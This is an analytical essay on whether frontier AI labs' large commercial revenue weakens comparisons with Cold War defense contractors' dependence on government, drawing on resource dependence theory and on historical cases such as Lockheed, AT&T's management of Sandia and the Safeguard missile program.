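# Whether frontier AI labs' commercial revenue makes Cold War defense dependence a weak analogy

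## What does the comparison with Cold War contractors claim?

Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, had net sales of $75 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, a 2026 essay by Dubach, says that 92.5 percent of the company's revenue comes from government contracts. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, get almost all their money from other sources. The essay puts the government's share at 5 percent for OpenAI and 2 percent for Anthropic, but it gives no source for these two figures, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude. The defense contracts that labs won in 2025 were also small compared with their other income.

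The gap is awkward for a common prediction about AI. Several writers expect the US government to gain control of frontier labs much as it gained control of its weapons makers during the Cold War, when it left them in private hands and became a customer they could not afford to lose. In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The government buys a firm's product in large amounts and over many years.
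2. The firm hires, builds and plans around those sales, until losing them would threaten its survival.
3. A firm in that position gives way when the customer makes demands, including demands that have little to do with the product.

The conclusion is that the government can control a firm without owning it. Commercial revenue bears on step 2, because a firm with other customers can sell to the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) for decades without coming to depend on those sales for survival. Without that dependence, step 3 does not follow.

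A dominant customer can reshape an industry without giving an order. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) recounts a Pentagon dinner in the fall of 1993, just after the Cold War, where William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, told about two dozen executives of leading contractors to plan for military spending to stay low. Within a couple of decades, dozens of firms had shrunk to five. Perry was only describing how much the government meant to buy, but that was reason enough for companies with few other buyers to merge or leave the business.

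### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

Dubach expects the labs to become defense contractors faster than Lockheed did, which took about fifty years. Government contracts run for years and do not lapse when a competitor releases a better model, so they appeal to companies that spend more than they take in. Classified work requires separate hiring, facilities and security procedures, which give a lab that has them an advantage rivals cannot quickly copy. Dubach calls the result a one-way ratchet.

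Two facts in the essay fit badly with a ratchet. The government share of revenue at Palantir, the data-analysis company that Dubach offers as the blueprint, fell from 58.2 percent in 2021 to 53.7 percent in 2025 because its commercial business grew. Dubach also calls switching costs close to prohibitive once a system sits inside classified networks, but those costs fall on the buyer. They give the lab a hold on the Pentagon, while Dubach is arguing that the Pentagon gains a hold on the lab.

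Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion out of concern for security. According to the notes in *AGI as National Security*, he predicts that a government-led AI project will appear by 2027 or 2028 and that the labs will "voluntarily" merge into it, in a relationship like the one Boeing and Lockheed have with the state. Sales play little part in his prediction, because the labs join once the government regards their work as a matter of national security. A small share of revenue from government contracts therefore would not weaken his prediction as it weakens Dubach's argument.

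*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, also predicts something like the defense industry, with private ownership and "public dependence". But in its account, the labs need government help with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets as well as with procurement. The essay describes an escalation that begins with mandatory reporting and testing, moves on to conditions on training and release, and only then reaches classified development and reliance on defense purchases.

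The research group Convergence Analysis has made the fullest case for considering forms of government control other than contracts. It argues that the US government will pursue "soft nationalization", gradually tightening its control over frontier labs through rules, agreements and pressure, and taking ownership only as a last resort. The group doubts that older cases are a good guide, because frontier AI has more than $1 trillion in private funding and affects the whole economy, unlike nuclear research. It also thinks outright seizure would meet fierce legal resistance and endanger the American lead. It therefore lists thirteen sets of levers, meaning things the government can grant, withhold or order that change what happens to a firm that refuses. They include inspections, board seats, approval of large training runs, limits on customers and control of computing power. The group ranks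 one-off contracts as the mildest form of government project, below joint research, partnerships to build military models, and the merger of labs into a federal agency.

If Convergence Analysis is right, the labs' commercial income removes only one of many sources of leverage over them. Whether the others can substitute for that one depends on what makes one organization need another.

### What makes one organization depend on another

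The standard account of dependence comes from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) objected to calling people or groups powerful without saying over whom. He argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties and rests on dependence. A's dependence on B rises with how much A values something B controls and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. An alternative that is ruinously expensive to switch to does not reduce that dependence. Emerson specified only these directions and left how the two factors combine to be determined by measurement.

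Emerson then defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance on A's part that B could overcome, and set it equal to A's dependence on B:

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The definition treats power as a potential that shows only when B demands something A would rather not do. Years of calm between a contractor and the Pentagon are therefore poor evidence of whether the Pentagon has power over the contractor. A customer can also use a firm's need for sales to extract something unrelated to those sales, as step 3 of the argument requires.

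A second equation, P(A over B) = D(B on A), gives A's power over B, and the difference between the two is the power advantage. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, illustrate this with General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily get car bodies in volume from anyone else, and Fisher had no other buyer of comparable size, so each had power over the other. A contractor's revenue share therefore measures only one side of the relationship, even for Lockheed, since a government with five big suppliers left depends heavily on each of them. The same is true for a lab whose model has no equal, and Emerson's equations give such a lab more power over the Pentagon. The Cairo Review essay infers, however, that once a model becomes indispensable, the state will be less willing to accept a vendor's veto over its use and will look for stronger tools.

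The weaker party can also make dependence less one-sided. It can learn to want less of what the other provides, find another source, make the stronger party want more of what it offers, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives. Commercial revenue gives the labs another source of money, and they had it before the Pentagon became a serious customer. Contractors have also looked for other sources. Scott and Davis (2007), in *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?*, report that firms in industries that sold more to the government were more likely to diversify into other lines of business, though they call the evidence indirect.

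Emerson distinguished all this from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that compliance hurts less. A lab that drops its objection to weapons work finds it easier to comply with the Pentagon but depends on it as much as before.

In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) built these ideas into a theory of how outsiders constrain organizations, now known as resource dependence theory. Jaquette's university lecture *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* sets out the three factors they used: the importance of the resource to the organization that receives it, the controlling party's discretion over who gets it, and the lack of alternatives.

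Pfeffer and Salancik studied how defense contractors replied to women seeking jobs at a time when the law required affirmative action. They found that favorable replies rose strongly with a firm's dependence on government. In a companion study, Israeli managers said how much return they would give up to invest in a government-created development area. Managers said they would give up more if the government accounted for a larger share of their firm's sales.

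Both results give step 3 limited support. A civil reply to a job applicant requires very little of a firm, and the Israeli managers answered a question without having to spend any money. Firms that sell more to the government may also face closer inspection, so a correlation can't establish whether they act out of a need for sales or fear of an audit.

The theory's wider record is mixed. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (*More than a Metaphor*, 2013) examined every article in 29 leading journals that cited the 1978 book and found that most of the citations were ceremonial. Pfeffer had complained ten years earlier that the theory had become a metaphor. When researchers tested it on mergers, alliances and boards of directors, its predictions largely held up. But Davis and Cobb point out that the early work on mergers and boards compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for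 the firms within them. None of these works gives a percentage of sales above which a firm starts to obey the buyer.

### What a revenue share leaves out

People in this debate usually cite the government revenue share, the fraction of a firm's sales that government pays for. It measures only part of the importance of one resource, money. Pfeffer and Salancik split importance into magnitude, the proportion of a firm's inputs or outputs that an exchange accounts for, and criticality, the firm's ability to keep going without it. The revenue share measures magnitude. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, stresses that a resource can be a tiny part of what an organization needs and still be critical, if the organization would stop functioning without it.

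Electricity, for example, can be critical to an office even if the office spends little on it, since a power failure may force it to close within the hour. Yet offices do not take orders from the electric company, because, as Jaquette notes, the company cannot simply refuse to sell. Similarly, an agency has much less power when it must issue a permit to anyone who meets the conditions than when it can refuse at its discretion.

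The share also doesn't measure how easily a firm could find other buyers. Suppose two firms each make 30 percent of their sales to the Pentagon, but one sells it radios that airlines would also buy and the other sells it torpedoes. The torpedo maker would have a much harder time replacing those sales.

If government contracts provide a low share of a frontier lab's revenue, that is good evidence that the lab doesn't depend on contract money, but not evidence about whether the government has leverage through chips, electricity, foreign customers or permission to release a model. This suggests two tests for any claim that the government has leverage over a lab.

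Contract income is large enough to matter if the prospect of losing it would change what the lab does. It should be compared with both the lab's other sales and the money investors are ready to supply, since either could replace it. Other customers also make demands that may conflict with the Pentagon's. Wry and colleagues think the most distinctive and most neglected idea in the 1978 book is that an organization faces many outside parties whose demands conflict. A lab that gives in to the Pentagon may lose business customers or staff, while a contractor with one dominant customer has fewer such conflicts to weigh.

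**If not, does the government control something else that the lab needs and cannot replace?** Each candidate has to pass all three tests of importance, discretion and alternatives. If one does, the contractor argument's conclusion that the government can control a lab without owning it would still hold, but the argument itself would fail because the control would not come from buying.

### Reward, block and command

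The contractor comparison also tends to treat two different government powers as one. As a customer or patron, the government can reward a firm with money and withhold it if the firm refuses its terms. It can also block a firm from getting what others would gladly provide, such as a foreign buyer's payment or a supplier's chips. Commercial revenue makes a lab less sensitive to the loss of a government contract, but it also gives the government more to obstruct. A lab that earns nearly everything from private customers risks nearly all its revenue when an agency can keep its product off the market, whereas Lockheed has few private sales to lose.

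The power to command differs from the power to reward or block. Scott and Davis quote the political scientist Charles Lindblom's remark that governments "exercise authority over other organizations". A legal order binds even a firm that has never sold the government anything and wants nothing from it. Emerson's idea of dependence is broad enough to cover most kinds of power, so one could say that a firm depends on the government to stay out of court. Baldwin, in *Power and Social Exchange*, argues that most power relations, though not necessarily all, can be described as exchange. It is more useful to limit dependence to reward and blocking and to treat command separately, because under the broader definition every bakery depends on the government and the term no longer distinguishes Lockheed.

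The kinds still interact. A government order is more useful when the firm that receives it is reluctant to challenge it, and a company that gets most of its revenue from one customer has strong reasons not to sue that customer. A lab with only 2 percent of its revenue at risk can afford to sue.

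## How much of their income did Cold War defense contractors get from government?

In the early 1960s, most big American aircraft makers got more than half of their sales from the federal government, and a few got nearly all of them. In *An Exploratory Analysis of Defense/Space Companies*, Weidenbaum (1965) compared orders with total sales for the 35 companies that had the largest Defense Department and NASA orders in fiscal 1962. Those orders equaled 97 percent of sales at McDonnell Aircraft, 81 percent at Lockheed and 65 percent at Boeing. Some large suppliers relied on this work much less. General Electric's orders, at $999 million, were more than double McDonnell's but equaled only 21 percent of its sales, and AT&T's equaled 4 percent.

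Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had helped develop the atomic bomb, gave a slightly higher figure for Lockheed in a June 1968 editorial, which The Saturday Evening Post's *50 Years Ago* (2018) reprints. He wrote that the company had won $10.6 billion in defense contracts over seven years and that 86% of its sales came from the government. In the same seven years, 38 companies each did more than $1 billion of business with the Pentagon.

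Recent shares are lower. Lockheed Martin made about 72 percent of its 2025 sales to the US government, including 63 percent to the Defense Department, according to the company-data site Medici List. RTX, formerly Raytheon, said in its annual report for 2024 that 54 percent of its sales came from defense and 46 percent from commercial work. Boeing's defense share in 2024 was 35.8 percent, according to Dubach.

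| Company | Period | Share of sales | What the share counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell | 1962 | 97% | Defense Department and NASA prime contracts | Weidenbaum |
| Grumman | 1962 | 92% | Same | Weidenbaum |
| Lockheed | 1962 | 81% | Same | Weidenbaum |
| North American Aviation | 1962 | 75% | Same | Weidenbaum |
| Raytheon | 1962 | 70% | Same | Weidenbaum |
| Boeing | 1962 | 65% | Same | Weidenbaum |
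| General Dynamics | 1962 | 65% | Same | Weidenbaum |
| Douglas | 1962 | 58% | Same | Weidenbaum |
| General Electric | 1962 | 21% | Same | Weidenbaum |
| Lockheed | 1960s | 86% | Sales to government, basis not stated | The Saturday Evening Post |
| Lockheed Martin | 2025 | 72% | All US government customers | Medici List |
| RTX | 2024 | 54% | Defense sales, including foreign buyers | RTX |
| Boeing | 2024 | 36% | Defense business, including foreign buyers | Dubach |

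### What the percentages count

These shares do not all measure the same thing, and a different method of counting can change a company's figure by twenty percentage points or more. Weidenbaum compared one year's orders with one year's sales, although a company may take several years to fill an order. This is why Republic Aviation, which made fighter planes, had a share above 100 percent.

He also counted only prime contracts, which a firm signs directly with the government, and warned that subcontracts could distort the ratios. In its list of the top contractors for fiscal 1958, the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that these firms passed on a very substantial portion of their awards to others. A company that did much of its military work as a subcontractor therefore relied on government more than its ratio suggests. Northrop may be an example. Its prime contracts equaled 44 percent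 of its sales in 1962, but a few years earlier Novick and Springer's *Economics of Defense Procurement and Small Business* had included it among companies with large proportions of military business.

A contractor's defense revenue can be much larger than its Pentagon prime contracts. For 2000, the research group PLRC lists $6.3 billion in prime contracts and $14.0 billion in defense revenue for Raytheon, and $15.1 billion and $18.0 billion for Lockheed Martin. The revenue figures include subcontracts and sales to foreign militaries, so not all of the difference came from the US government.

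Counting only Pentagon awards can understate how much a contractor received from government. Government Executive's *Top 200 Government Contractors 1-100* (1997) shows that Lockheed Martin won $14.0 billion from the Defense Department in fiscal 1996 and another $5.7 billion from civilian agencies. Civilian agencies accounted for 29 percent of its federal awards, compared with 3 percent at McDonnell Douglas.

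Dubach's figure for Lockheed Martin, 92.5 percent from government contracts, is far above the 72 percent in the table, probably because it includes foreign governments. Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K* for 2025 describes its principal customers as agencies of the US government and allies. The F-35 fighter accounts for 27 percent of the company's sales, and 19 foreign countries have committed to buying it. The 72 percent figure is the better measure of how much Lockheed Martin depends on US government money, but the US government also has a say over much of the rest, since many allies buy American weapons through the Pentagon.

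The US government's share of RTX's sales must be below 54 percent, because some of the company's defense sales go to other customers. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, which reproduces RTX's annual filing, attributes a "substantial majority" of those defense sales to the US government.

Given these differences, Lockheed's decline from 81 to 72 percent may reflect only a change in method. Boeing's fall from 65 to 36 percent is harder to explain that way, because the later figure is much lower even though it includes foreign military customers. So even one of the five largest contractors can now earn most of its revenue from other sources.

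### How sales turned into control

A company that built bombers could sell them at home only to the government. The armed services bought different things, but they all followed the Armed Services Procurement Regulation, and Weidenbaum stresses that the government set its terms unilaterally. The government could cancel a contract partway through, and it could decide afterward how much profit the contractor could keep, through a procedure called renegotiation.

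Much of the government's control began before a weapon went into production. Novick and Springer of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, explained in the late 1950s that the military wanted equipment at the limit of what science allowed, and that very few companies could take the financial risk of developing it. The government therefore paid for development. North American Aviation received $421 million in military research and development contracts in fiscal 1954 through 1956, while its net worth in 1956 was $153 million. A firm earned its main return only if the military ordered the finished weapon, so after spending years on a design, it depended on one customer's decision.

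When the government pays to develop a technology, it also gets rights to it. Lockheed Martin tells its shareholders that the government may use inventions developed under government contracts or with government funding, and may let the company's competitors use them. A contractor that threatens to stop working for the government therefore cannot be sure of being able to withhold its technology.

The government also owned many of the factories and tools that contractors used. Weidenbaum compared six aerospace companies with six manufacturers of similar size that sold mainly to private customers, such as American Can and Union Carbide. The aerospace companies owned plant and equipment worth 7 percent of their sales, compared with 26 percent for the other group, which he took as a sign of how much the government supplied to them. The sample is small, and building aircraft differs from making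 cans in other ways, but the gap is large. Aerospace shareholders benefited from the arrangement, earning 13.8 percent on their investment in 1962, compared with 9.2 percent in the other group. The arrangement also made the business harder to leave, because contractors could not convert factories they did not own to civilian work.

Contractors relied on the Pentagon for cash as well. The government made progress payments while work was under way, so a firm did not have to finance an aircraft itself until delivery. If the payments stopped, the firm would soon have to find money for wages and suppliers elsewhere. Private lenders were not an easy substitute. Weidenbaum found that Moody's rated the aerospace companies' bonds Baa and Ba, below the A and Aa ratings of the civilian manufacturers' bonds.

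New weapons had no market price, so the government based its payments on what the work cost. Officials therefore had to check contractors' books, which was likely to give them opinions about how the companies spent money. Under some contracts, the government covered the costs and added a fee. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aircraft industry, describes an incentive contract under which the manufacturer shared in any savings or overrun, up to a limit beyond which it bore all the extra cost. These incentive contracts required more elaborate cost accounting.

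Officials also took part in decisions about the work itself. The essay *Pentagon Capitalism* summarizes a 1970 book of the same name by Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering who read the Pentagon's procurement manuals. Contractors needed permission to subcontract. Contracting officers could review a firm's designs and order changes, and some of the offices supervising contracts were inside the contractors' plants. Melman counted about 15,000 people who negotiated contracts and 40,000 who checked that firms complied. He thought the Pentagon had stopped being a customer and instead ran its contractors the way the head office of General Electric or Ford ran its divisions.

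Melman relied heavily on manuals, which are better evidence of what officials were allowed to do than of how often they did it. But the rules covered much more than the product. Weidenbaum lists limits on overtime, foreign purchases and charitable contributions, and requirements on patents and pay. He thought federal habits might even have held down executive salaries, since the average aerospace chief earned $148,600, about a third less than the $222,600 earned by heads of the civilian companies.

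Weidenbaum concluded that the contractors were becoming an unusual kind of regulated industry, one that might at times deserve the term "semi-nationalized". The government, their customer, regulated them through terms it wrote into their contracts, whereas an electric utility could argue its case before an independent commission.

By his account, most of these requirements came with the contract, so General Electric had to accept them for its military work just as Lockheed did, whatever share of its sales that work provided. But leaving was harder for Lockheed. Novick and Springer report that some companies able to use their resources for nonmilitary purposes tried doing business with the military once or twice and then said "never again". Lockheed could not do the same, because its dependence on military sales made it hard to give up the contracts that gave the government control over its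 work.

### Lost sales or assets with no other use?

Leaving government work could be expensive because a company would lose sales, or because its plants and people could not earn money any other way. The two usually went together, but a competition in 1962 helps separate them. Boeing and General Dynamics each got about 65 percent of their revenue from government that year, and both wanted to build the TFX, a warplane later named the F-111. Boeing also had a successful line of jet airliners. General Dynamics was deep in debt after its Convair division lost $400 million on aircraft, and *Pentagon Capitalism* quotes a newspaper report that warned of more serious trouble if it failed to win the contract. General Dynamics had much more to fear from being turned down, because it had fewer alternatives and less money in reserve.

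When military orders collapsed after the Second World War, contractors tried to find other work. *The Jetmakers* records that Convair made kitchen ranges, freezers and buses, and suffered large losses. Grumman made aluminum canoes and truck bodies. Fairchild made radio cabinets, small boats and four-wheeled toy vehicles, with unsatisfactory results. Lockheed did well with a consumer finance company, but that business didn't use its aircraft plants. Boeing and Douglas only went back to making airliners, which used the skills they already had.

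Two decades later, Weidenbaum still saw a "singular lack of success" in efforts to sell outside government. When military orders fell in the mid-1960s, contractors attended conferences on conversion to civilian work but generally waited for the government to ask for proposals before spending much of their own money. Even their main ventures outside aerospace were for government customers, such as training centers for the federal Job Corps and small studies for the state of California. Specialization had spread from their machinery to their staff and management habits. They were used to one buyer's specifications and accounting rules and had little practice in finding out what other customers wanted.

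Lockheed later returned to airliners with the L-1011 TriStar, which, as Dubach recounts, nearly destroyed the company and led to a government loan guarantee in 1971. A firm that diversifies to become less dependent on the government can end up more dependent if the new business fails.

The high shares in the table were therefore partly a result of specialization. Firms that could easily make other products did so, and their shares fell, while firms that could not stayed near the top of the list. This makes it hard to tell how much of the government's control over contractors came from the percentage itself. Specialized assets seem to have mattered more, since General Electric could accept very large military orders without becoming dependent on them.

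Swings in military spending made this dependence riskier. Republic Aviation's sales rose from $58 million in 1950 to $547 million in 1955, then fell to $269 million in 1957, according to figures in Novick and Springer, who called the pattern "feast-or-famine". A company with few private customers had little other income when military spending fell, so each new contract mattered more.

### Did a high share mean obedience?

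In Weidenbaum's study, the best-documented case of the government asserting its power as a buyer is a dispute over computers. The General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, complained that a contractor was leasing computer systems when it would have been cheaper for the government to buy them and supply them to the firm. The contractor replied that renting made more sense because computers went out of date so quickly. The auditors answered that the government was in effect paying most of the rent and so "should have the right to manage" the equipment at the least cost to itself.

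Officials claimed the right to run a contractor's computers because its pricing was based on cost. A private customer would rarely claim this right, and most companies would regard the decision as their own. Weidenbaum does not report whether the contractor gave in, so the case shows how far officials thought their authority extended, but not how far firms obeyed.

The TFX contract is evidence that contractors also had power over the Pentagon. General Dynamics won it, although *Pentagon Capitalism* describes Boeing's bid as considerably better qualified. Melman argued that the Pentagon chose General Dynamics to keep it available as a supplier. If that is right, the company's desperate finances helped it, because the Pentagon did not want to lose one of the few firms that could build such an aircraft. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said the reason was that the Air Force and Navy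 versions of the General Dynamics design had more parts in common. The company's debts show that it needed the contract, but not that this need decided the award.

Melman took the case as proof of the Pentagon's control, since a head office also rescues a struggling division it wants to keep. The facts fit Emerson's account of mutual dependence at least as well, because a buyer that cannot let a supplier fail loses its most serious threat, which is to stop buying.

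How much choice the Pentagon had depended on how far a project had progressed. Weidenbaum writes that it could choose among alternative sellers, while Novick and Springer write that few suppliers, if any, could deliver a finished weapon on schedule without having worked on its development. These claims are compatible, because several companies might compete for a new aircraft, but once one of them had spent years designing it, a replacement would have had to start again. Weidenbaum agrees that this gave a company partway through a program more bargaining power. Contractors also knew more about their products than officials did, which helped them negotiate changes, and they could assign many engineers, accountants and lawyers to the negotiations. The government had no well-developed arsenals of its own, so it relied on contractors for most of the skill needed to make weapons.

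Contractors could also bypass the Pentagon and appeal to Congress. In the editorial that The Saturday Evening Post reprints, Lapp argued that members of Congress protected weapons programs because they brought jobs to their districts. Congress insisted on a nuclear-powered airplane against the best scientific advice, he wrote, and the country spent about $1.5 billion on it before giving up. The Pentagon was not entirely free to punish its contractors, because its budget depended on legislators who wanted them to stay in business.

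Lapp and Melman both saw firms that depended on military contracts, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions. Lapp thought corporations were pressuring the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. Melman (1974), in *How the Military Economy Works*, placed the system's "top directorate" in government. Revenue shares cannot settle the disagreement because they measure only the seller's dependence. The evidence favors Melman on daily matters such as costs, designs and subcontracts, but officials had much less freedom to decide whether a weapons program or a large contractor survived.

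Officials are probably no freer today than during the Cold War. The five remaining big contractors together receive about a third of the Defense Department's annual contract obligations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Lapp's remedy shows how hard it already was in the 1960s to separate the two sides. He suggested that the government might refuse new contracts to any company that did more than half of its business with the Defense Department. Judging by the 1962 shares, which include NASA work, the rule would have shut out most of the country's big aircraft makers and left the Pentagon with few experienced firms to build its planes.

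## What did Bell Labs and other mostly civilian firms owe to defense work?

AT&T, the regulated monopoly that provided most American telephone service, received $478.5 million in orders from the Defense Department and NASA in fiscal 1962. By Weidenbaum's count, those orders equaled only 4 percent of its sales. Yet AT&T designed missiles and radar networks for the military, and for about 44 years it managed Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers nuclear weapons. It had these close ties to the government even though its share of sales from such orders was among the lowest of the large contractors, so a low share does not show that a firm was independent of government.

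### One contract, three denominators

Military money at AT&T passed through several companies. Noll (2015), an engineer who worked at Bell Labs, describes their structure in *Memories*, his history of the labs. AT&T owned the local telephone companies, the long-distance lines and Western Electric, which manufactured the equipment. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs, which developed technology for both the telephone network and the military. The whole group was called the Bell System. An Army missile contract could therefore be large relative to Bell Labs' business, moderate relative to Western Electric's and very small relative to AT&T's.

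The Department of Defense's *100 Companies and 118 Subsidiary Corporations* ranks AT&T eighth among military contractors in fiscal 1960 and lists about $452 million for Western Electric. (AT&T was also eighth in a list that TIME printed during the Vietnam War.) Western Electric seems to have handled most of the group's military orders, so they must have made up well over 4 percent of its own sales. If, purely for illustration, those sales were a quarter of AT&T's 1962 revenue, orders of that size would equal about 15 percent of them.

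At Bell Labs the share was higher still, at least in wartime. According to an exhibit at Morven, a museum in New Jersey, the staff grew from 4,600 to 9,000 during the Second World War. If all the newcomers did military work and everyone else kept working on telephones, 49 percent of the staff would have been doing military work. Each engineer who moved from telephones to radar would have raised that share.

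The peacetime share is harder to determine, because contract awards do not separate design from manufacture. Noll reports that the Bell System spent about 2.8 percent of its revenue on research and development in the mid-1960s. Applied to AT&T's 1962 revenue, that rate gives roughly $330 million, less than the company's defense and space orders that year. If only a tenth of those orders had paid for work at Bell Labs, they would have equaled about 15 percent of the Bell System's research and development spending. So the military could easily have been an important customer of Bell Labs while accounting for only a small share of AT&T's revenue.

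AT&T's 4 percent also leaves out Sandia, because the laboratory's money came from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of making nuclear weapons. The figure people would normally use to measure AT&T's ties to the government therefore omits one of the closest ties.

Whether to measure defense work as a share of a division's work or of the whole company's depends on who makes the decision. A manager in a missile division, whose staff would have no work without the Army, had every reason to care about the next contract. AT&T's president, who accepted or refused the largest commitments, had much less reason to care. Bell Labs also didn't need military money to support the science that made it famous. According to Noll, research took only about 12 percent of the laboratory's budget and around 0.3 percent of the Bell System's revenue, which telephone customers could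 easily cover.

### Why AT&T took the work

Much of the military work grew out of earlier military work. According to its company history, Western Electric signed its first radar contract in 1940 and supplied some 57,000 radar units during the war, more than any other American company. In February 1945 it agreed to study an anti-aircraft missile for the Army, which led to the Nike family of missiles. Ten years later an Army colonel asked for an 18-month study of defenses against future threats, including intercontinental missiles. Bell Laboratories (1975), in its own history of the project, describes the twenty years of development that followed, ending with a working missile defense site in North Dakota.

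AT&T presented its defense work as public service. A Western Electric handbook for new managers names two major goals: better communications for the Bell System and help for the government in defense and space. Such statements are easy to make, and being useful to the government had an obvious political advantage. Noll writes that the federal government tried for decades to break up the Bell System, usually by asking it to give up Western Electric. According to the Morven exhibit, war work let the company show that it was indispensable when critics attacked its monopoly.

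Sandia is the best case for telling these motives apart, because AT&T refused to make any money from it. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) tells the story from the laboratory's archives. The University of California had been running Sandia as an offshoot of Los Alamos, and its regents thought a university should not make ordnance in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Commission asked Mervin Kelly, the executive vice president of Bell Labs, to study the problem, and his findings supported a move to industrial management. The commission chose AT&T in May 1949. At the commission's request, President Truman wrote to Leroy Wilson, AT&T's president, that the job was a chance to perform "an exceptional service in the national interest".

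Four months earlier, the Justice Department had sued AT&T under the antitrust laws. When officials visited Wilson at the end of May, he raised the lawsuit, the amount of defense work AT&T already had, and his preference for an arrangement without profit or fee, according to Sandia Lab News (2019). According to Furman, Wilson asked how the government could want AT&T because it combined research and manufacturing while suing to separate the two. The commission's lawyers took the question to the Justice Department, whose officials saw no antitrust reason not to proceed. Wilson still wanted the record to show that the government had approached AT&T, and he wanted Truman to hear of his concern personally.

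According to a memo in Wilson's files, David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, reported back that Truman thought AT&T need not worry. Lilienthal also hinted that the Justice Department had no plans to press the case over Western Electric. Wilson accepted the job on July 1.

This does not prove a bargain. The Justice Department later refused AT&T's request to postpone the case, although little happened until 1951. Furman thinks the company's tradition of public service also mattered, but her report came out of Sandia while AT&T still ran it, so one would expect it to take a generous view of AT&T's motives. The memo is better evidence because Wilson wrote it for his own files and it records a hint that AT&T would hardly have wanted to publicize. It shows at least that he had the lawsuit in mind when he considered the government's request.

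AT&T settled the Justice Department's antitrust case in 1956 by accepting strict regulation, and it kept Western Electric, which the department had wanted to split into three competing companies. Furman writes that the Defense Department became AT&T's ally in its antitrust battles, which gave the company a reason besides contract income to stay useful to the military.

### What a company gains by refusing a fee

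The Sandia contract left the government with very little money to withhold. General James McCormack, who negotiated for the commission, had wanted to pay AT&T a fee so that the commission could make the company pay for its blunders. Fred Lack of Western Electric insisted on no profit and no fee. In return he wanted freedom, and he rejected a draft with detailed rules on costs. The two sides agreed that Sandia would follow "good industrial practice".

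The government reimbursed the costs, owned the buildings, and accepted liability to third parties, even for accidents caused by the contractor's negligence. Western Electric set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, with $1,000 of capital, which Sandia put into savings bonds. Furman writes that a US marshal who came on legal business in 1979 could not believe it when the staff showed him a box holding all the corporation's assets.

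AT&T gave up profit on Sandia but escaped much of the close supervision that the aerospace companies had accepted along with the payments they depended on. The government still controlled security and the patents on Sandia's inventions, though AT&T got a license to use the inventions. Until 1983, AT&T could not sell Sandia any of its own products except communications equipment. Furman concludes that the company had little to gain except goodwill.

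Refusing a fee also protected AT&T's reputation. Critics had called the chemical company DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits from the First World War, and Wilson did not want AT&T to face the same accusation.

Technical interest probably mattered less at Sandia than in missile defense. When AT&T took over, only 14 of Sandia's 1,742 employees came from the Bell System. By 1953 the number was still only about 70, but they filled the top jobs. The same small circle of people also advised the government. Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Labs, sat on the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee when the commission asked for his company's help. In *William Baker*, an interview published by the American Institute of Physics, Baker, who worked under Buckley, recalls that Truman later made Buckley the first presidential science adviser. Ties like these can make a request hard to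 refuse, and a company's share of revenue from defense doesn't measure them.

### Could a firm with a low share walk away?

AT&T's clearest attempt to leave military work came in 1970. Bell Labs was the principal contractor for Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles that the Nixon administration wanted mainly to protect American missile silos. In *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard*, Kissinger (1970) told President Nixon that Bell Labs had wanted for some time to get out once it finished the second phase. Its executives now said that the system would do little good even if it met every specification, because a few enemy missiles could knock out the radars and simple Chinese decoys could shrink the area it defended almost to nothing.

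Laurence Lynn, the aide who had met the executives, did not believe this was the real reason. The objections had been public for at least a year. He had earlier understood that Bell Labs disliked public criticism of its defense role and was tired of the project. In his understanding, the project had absorbed much of the lab's energy and was turning from a research problem into a management problem. Now he wondered whether costs were rising or whether the lab's engineers had found a serious fault. Nixon guessed in a handwritten note on Kissinger's memo that the reason was "their scientists & P.R. fears".

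The White House had more to fear than AT&T did. Lynn thought it would "seal the fate of the program" if people learned that the company building Safeguard had no confidence in it. Neither memo proposes threatening AT&T with the loss of other contracts, and the threat would have been weak because only 4 percent of the company's sales were at stake. The government depended on AT&T for expertise it could not easily replace, as it depended on aircraft makers partway through a program, but AT&T needed the government's money far less.

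Even so, AT&T did not leave quickly. In letters to the Army early in 1970, it had discussed finishing the second phase and withdrawing gradually, and in October 1975 Bell Labs was still writing up the project under an Army contract. By then the system had become operational at only one site, which Congress soon closed (Burr, 2000, *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*). AT&T could afford to leave at any time, but it stayed until it had built a system that its own executives had called close to useless. A contractor can feel bound to finish a job even if it doesn't need the revenue, and an abrupt departure would have caused the scandal that the White House feared.

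AT&T's work at Sandia lasted much longer. Its first contract ran only to the end of 1953, and it could have left at any renewal without losing any profit. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor*, AT&T stayed until October 1, 1993. It then handed over to what is now Lockheed Martin. An antitrust case had broken up the Bell System nine years earlier, so AT&T no longer had a telephone monopoly to protect. That fits the idea that AT&T had stayed partly for goodwill, though the dates alone cannot establish it.

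DuPont did leave, and then came back. In 1942 the Army wanted it to build and run a plant at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. The company was reluctant until General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, told its executives that the president wanted it done. The Nuclear Museum says they came to see the job as a patriotic duty and insisted on a fee of one dollar. DuPont gave up Hanford after the war, and General Electric took over in September 1946, according to *Plutonium Production* (Physics Today, 1951). Leaving was easier because another large company was able and willing to run the plant.

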